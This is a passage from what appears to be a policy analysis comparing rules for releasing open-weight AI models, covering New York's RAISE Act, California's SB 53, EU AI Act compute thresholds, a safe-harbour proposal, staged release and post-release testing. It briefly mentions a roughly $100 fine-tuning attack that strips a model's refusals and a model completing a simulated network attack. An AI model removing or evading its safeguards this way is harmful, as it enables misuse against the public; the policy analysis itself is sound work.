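Revenue is an odd measure for open-weight developers, since they give their main product away. A lab with billions from investors but few sales could publish the most capable open-weight model without having to write a safety framework or summarise its risk assessments. Incident reporting also works less well for these developers, because they can't see what people do with private copies. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the changes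 agreed when New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act let a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when reporting an incident with a model modified by someone unaffiliated with it.

A computing threshold also misses models that developers build cheaply with help from stronger ones. According to JD Supra, the original RAISE Act tried to close this gap by covering any model distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million. The amended definition drops this provision. In SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need another law. From January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

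SB 53 handles one problem better than a rule based on the best downloadable model, because its baseline doesn't rise with each new release. It excludes the risk from information that people can already find, but only if they can find it somewhere "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't dismiss a danger by pointing out that another developer's model gives the same help.

### The EU's exemption for open-source models

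The EU's AI Act also has an exemption for open models, but it doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of such models, including open-source ones, must notify the Commission and take steps to make them safe and secure. Developers of less powerful open-source models may be exempt from some other duties, such as appointing a representative in the EU, though the law firm Freshfields describes the conditions for this as stringent.

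European law therefore withdraws the exemption at about the point where American review would begin. The Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. Training at that level would cost about $21 million on the same assumptions. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2, 2027 to make older models comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

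The difference between the two thresholds could matter for Kimi K3. A common rule of thumb for the main training run is:

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × training tokens*

K3 reportedly uses about 104 billion parameters for each token. If Moonshot trained it on 20 trillion tokens, a figure one of its executives mentioned when defending the model, training took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU would then presume that K3 poses systemic risk, while California wouldn't count it as a frontier model. Later training would add to the total, but it would have to use about seven times as many operations as the initial training to reach California's threshold.

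After releasing a model's weights, a developer can't do much of what regulators ask of developers of closed models. Özcan and colleagues report that the EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges this and encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning the people who build on their models.

The Commission also has a test for people who modify models. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a modifier becomes responsible as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the original amount is unknown and the model poses systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* adds that a modifier who exceeds the limit with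 a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for such models.

On the same assumptions as before, that fallback limit equals about $7 million of computing. The attack that O'Brien and colleagues used on their small models cost around $100. The EU's test rightly exempts ordinary start-ups, but it also misses almost anyone who only wants to remove a model's refusals.

### Antitrust protection in return for open weights

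Leading AI companies want to share information with each other about threats such as distillation and theft, but worry that antitrust law forbids it. Just Security reports that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other labs. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes giving labs legal protection, known as a safe harbour, for sharing this information. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

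Unlike the other rules, this one would create open-weight models that might not otherwise exist. The scheme itself would have made possible some of the harm that the evaluations prevented, so its effect on risk depends heavily on how strict the evaluations are. The scheme would also give American users alternatives to Chinese models, which is its main purpose.

The proposal would affect only labs that want the legal protection. Neither a Chinese lab nor an American start-up with nothing to share would claim it. The schedule could also pressure the evaluators, just as Moonshot's announced date for releasing K3's weights left only four days to act on the British and American findings. A lab could avoid this problem by choosing a model far behind the frontier, which would probably pass easily but offer users less.

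### Release in stages

OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse, then published it later that year. Mira Murati, who was at OpenAI then, now runs Thinking Machines (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). Her company has a more detailed plan for releasing models in stages.

A model would first go to a small group of users, then become a monitored public service, and perhaps finally be released for download. Thinking Machines would add a stage before the download, in which customers fine-tune the model through a service while the company keeps the weights. Customers would get most of the benefits of an open model, and the company could still cut off anyone who misused it. Vetted defenders would get access early enough to patch their systems and build detection tools. The company says it would widen access only when the evidence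 supports it, and might never publish the weights.

A government could require a stage like this for any model above a capability threshold. The developer could sell access in the meantime, so it would lose less than during a 30-day wait with no customers. Özcan and colleagues suggest another stage, in which only credentialed researchers can download the weights, as the UK Biobank does with medical data. They warn that running such a scheme takes money and staff. The weights can also leak, as they did when somebody posted Meta's first LLaMA model online.

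Thinking Machines admits that its plan isn't a complete standard. It hasn't settled what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. Until it does, a company under commercial pressure could call almost any result good enough.

### Testing soon after release

The government could also let developers publish what they like, and promise to test every leading open-weight model itself within, say, a week of its release. This would require no work from developers, and the tests could include Chinese models.

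CAISI already tests open-weight models after release, but it took about three weeks each with GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Results within a week would help hosting companies decide which models to offer and help defenders know which attacks to expect. The results would come too late to change the release, and attackers would have the model during the week of testing. Testing after release works best for a model with only a small lead, when the main concern is the next release.

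### Four models under each rule

The table applies each rule to four models as if the rule had been in force when they came out. The hacking threshold is the level of the best public closed models. The American model is hypothetical. It matches that level, took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and comes from a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The start-up has spent $100,000 retraining Kimi K3 for security work, which buys about 1% of the computing that would make the start-up a provider under the EU's test.

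gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion parameters. Even if it used all of them for every token, OpenAI would have needed about 140 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations in the main training run. It actually uses about 5 billion, so it is very probably below the EU's threshold too.

| Rule | Kimi K3 | gpt-oss-120b | American open model at the public frontier | Start-up's version of K3 | Burden | Risk that changes |
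|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current exemption | Not reviewed | Not reviewed | Not reviewed | Not reviewed | None | None |
| Hacking threshold for every model | No, too far behind | No | Yes | No, unless retraining adds a lot of skill | Up to 30 days, with secure storage | Hacking |
| Review if better than any download | Yes, if Moonshot takes part | Possibly, for biology | Yes | Only if it beats K3 and all others | Up to 30 days, after a first test | Misuse that is new to attackers |
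| State laws | Probably not covered | Almost certainly not covered | Covered, but no official test | Not covered | Published reports; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | Careless or dishonest releases |
| EU AI Act | Probably covered, as a systemic risk | Probably exempt from some duties | Covered, as a systemic risk | Not covered as a new provider | Notice to the Commission, plus safety work | Several severe risks, mainly before release |
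| Safe harbour | No | Only if OpenAI joined | Only if the developer joins | No | Independent evaluation and a release schedule | Could rise or fall, since it adds open models |
| Staged release above the hacking threshold | No, though Moonshot ran an 11-day service period | No | Yes | No | Weeks as a hosted service | Hacking and accidents |
| Testing soon after release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if many people use it | None for the developer | Harm that hosts and defenders can still prevent |

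The rules differ most in how they treat an American open-weight model at the frontier, and nobody has released one yet. The best American open-weight model so far, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the frontier in December 2026.

K3 is a harder case for any rule tied to the frontier because it completed a simulated attack on a company network despite trailing the best closed models by a long way. A lower, fixed threshold would have covered K3, but Moonshot would still have had to volunteer for review, and the number of models to review would grow every year as others passed the same level.

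Hardly any rule covers a start-up that retrains an existing model, and that is probably right. Most companies retrain models for ordinary reasons, and a criminal who removes a model's refusals won't submit the result for review. Reviewing the original model is a better way to deal with that danger, if the reviewers retrain it as an attacker might and test the result.

Officials could also combine the rules by using training computation to pick models for a short hacking test, then asking for a full review only of those that beat every model already available to download. The developer could offer the model as a service during the review. Judging by overall scores, Ergo would have been released without a full review under this approach, because Kimi K3.1 Pro already scored higher.
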